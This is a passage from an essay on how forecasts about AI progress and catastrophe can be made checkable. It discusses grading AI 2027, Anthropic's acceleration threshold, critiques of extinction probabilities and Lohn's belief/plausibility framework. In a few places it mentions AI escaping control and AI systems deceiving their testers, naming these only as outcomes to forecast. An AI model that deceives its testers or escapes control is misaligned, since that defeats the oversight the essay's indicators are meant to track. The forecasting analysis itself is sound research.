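The book also compares how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have, as CXO Advisory notes in a chapter-by-chapter summary. Suppose an expert is 70% confident in her theory. She says in advance that a certain event has an 80% chance if her theory is right and a 30% chance if her rival's is. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to

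(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 40%.

Tetlock's experts usually revised their views much less than this kind of calculation required. People on both sides of the argument about AI will be able to make similar excuses. If there is no catastrophe, those who predicted one can say that companies became more careful. Those who expected no catastrophe can call a terrible accident bad luck.

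### What a forecaster can fix in advance

A condition can be stated precisely. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI has to be a plausible cause of the speed-up. In early November the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

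The written threshold gave outsiders a definite standard to hold Anthropic to. They could still dispute whether it had been met, because the company judges its own expectations, and an expectation is harder to check than an observation.

A forecaster can also name early indicators that people can check before they know whether the condition will hold. If she expects AI to escape control by 2030 because it will speed up AI research, she can forecast how large the speed-up will be next June. Indicators about existing systems, such as how often they deceive their testers, are safer still, because a later pause can't change them. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does something similar for a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It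 leaves two open, rates two others as too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Forecasts for a single year can be scored soon after they are made. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to forecast AI developments in 2025, partly to track how closely events were following the path described in *AI 2027*. But early indicators are better evidence of whether events are following a predicted path than of the final outcome. In the conditional-trees study, even the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 removed less than 4% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

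### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, have graded its predictions several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's figures for 2025 with what had happened. It gave each prediction a pace, so that if the story had a test score rising by 20 points in a year and the score rose by 13, the pace was 65%. The overall pace was also about 65%, and they raised it to about 75% in July as more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70% to 90%.

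Part of that spread comes from how the authors combine the predictions. In February, seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75%. Averaging by category gave 66% at most, and the authors preferred this lower figure. A critic pointed out that even this hid the measure closest to the story's main idea, AI's boost to AI research. The authors estimated that boost at only 17% of what they had predicted for that date, while test scores and data-centre construction pulled the average up.

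AI 2027's political predictions were less accurate than its technological ones. By August, China had not merged its AI projects, which the scenario has it doing in mid-2026. The biggest numerical error was in how prominent AI would be in public opinion. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the forecasters judged the real lead to be two months at most.

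The measure that had lagged badly was then five months ahead of *AI 2027*, based on the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November report. Their most aggressive model had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance. In August they had been mildly encouraged that three forecasting methods gave similar dates, but this agreement was weak evidence because the same three people had chosen the inputs for all three methods.

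A 4% forecast of something that happens scores 0.96², or 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score. But the 1.7 is inferred rather than measured. It is METR's overall factor of 2 raised to the power of 0.8, the share of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part. The 4% forecast is also only one of the model's many predictions, and if the model is well calibrated, about one in 25 of the events it gives a 4% chance should happen.

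Lifland and colleagues reported the error in the same post as their new forecast, listed possible causes, and admitted that they couldn't yet tell which was right, instead of making the excuses that Tetlock heard. One of their new methods keeps the old model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimates. Filtering on only the November estimate gives a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. That date deserves caution because it comes from a small fraction of the simulations, run on a model they think has something wrong in it. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't have this problem, range from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

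Mowshowitz was less impressed by the revision. He thought people should have changed their views months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying, and wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important" compared with what happens next. That is sensible advice for someone making plans, but readers deciding how far to trust the next forecast have little evidence other than past failures.

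These checks test how fast AI is improving, how much computing power and revenue companies have, and how much AI speeds up research. The forecast's model underestimated the research speedup, which counts against critics who had thought the forecast too aggressive. The checks don't test whether a race would end with AI killing nearly everyone, or whether slowing down would prevent it. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a claim that a system is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". The checks also don't test how a slowdown would change the forecast dates, because there hadn't yet been a substantial one.

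### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to governments relying on such forecasts, but not to the forecasts as research. They think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number based on someone's intuition isn't one.

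Narayanan and Kapoor compare forecasting AI with forecasting asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model of how technology and governance will develop, so they think AI forecasts rest only on the forecaster's judgement.

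A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because exaggerating the chance of rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, she is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but this adds only 0.01², or 0.0001, to her average Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts to be fairly confident of telling which is better with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of her range.

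This argument is strongest for very small probabilities. If the true risk were 0.1%, a forecast of 20% would add about 0.04 to the score, and the error would show up within a few dozen similar events. But there are no similar events, and that is a bigger problem than the scoring rule.

Some forecasters reply that a probability doesn't need precedents, since astronomers on a planet that nothing had ever hit could still calculate the danger from a moon-sized rock heading towards it. But the astronomers could do this because they agreed about gravity, whereas people who disagree about AI catastrophe disagree about the mechanism. A year without disaster also fits most of their theories equally well.

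One of the essay's readers gave a better reply, that uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an event without precedent. They want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be worthwhile if the risk were high. A government can't avoid that question by ignoring the estimates, since leaving companies alone makes sense only if it thinks the danger is small or that restrictions wouldn't help.

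Another reader argued that probabilities are useless for AI because it has no clear "no mitigation" baseline. If astronomers could certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the all-things-considered risk would be about zero, but someone would still have to deflect it. Forecasters can leave human action out of an asteroid forecast but not an AI forecast, because people build AI, and companies work on controlling their systems anyway to satisfy customers who want products that do as they are told. This is a good reason to spell out the baseline, but it doesn't make the probabilities useless. Saeri and colleagues described two levels of effort to their experts and got usefully different answers for each, though the descriptions could have been more precise.

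Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of milestones and economic effects, where a forecaster can build up a record, provided that the outcome is clear. As an example of how this goes wrong, they cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, a definition they think gives policymakers very little information. Tetlock and colleagues go further, arguing in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that well-designed contests can test the rival views of human nature behind policy debates. So far, contests about AI have done this better for the speed of progress than for extinction.

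### Forecasts without a single probability

In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn proposes keeping the numbers but reporting ignorance separately. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your *Belief* in a star, the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6 because you know that at least one of the six sides has a star. Its *Plausibility*, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, is 4/6 because two sides are blank. If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

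An expert on AI could similarly divide 100% between certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. Lohn shows that very different divisions can give the same probability.

| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

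In both rows, the probability is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. An official who hears "25%" can't tell whether the expert has strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely or almost no evidence. Lohn suggests that officials also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Those questions would improve most conversations about p(doom). They would also help with conditional forecasts, because an expert might have some evidence about what happens if development continues at full speed and hardly any about what happens under a treaty. The drawback is that no outcome can prove an expert wrong if she answers as in the second row, because she has claimed only near-total ignorance. Officials still have to make decisions, and a Brier score is calculated from a single probability, so the triplet works better as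 a supplement to a forecast than as a replacement.

### What a checkable forecast states

Other people can check a conditional forecast only if the forecaster publishes more than a condition and a probability. The table lists what she needs to state, with an invented forecast as an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome and deadline | By 31 December 2027, METR reports that AI systems working alone do AI research better than the best human team does without AI |
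| Condition, with a threshold | None of the four largest AI companies halts training of its most capable models for more than 60 days in total |
| Probability if the condition holds | 65%, given the evidence available today |
| Probability if it fails | 30% |
| Chance that it holds | 75%, which makes the overall forecast 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.30, or about 56% |
| Effect or evidence | The gap between 65% and 30% is partly a sign of how alarming the evidence has become, so it doesn't measure what a halt would do |
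| Early indicator | 70% chance that by June METR estimates that AI is speeding up progress at least 2.5 times; if it doesn't, the 65% falls to 40% |
| Who decides unclear cases | A named person with no stake in the result |
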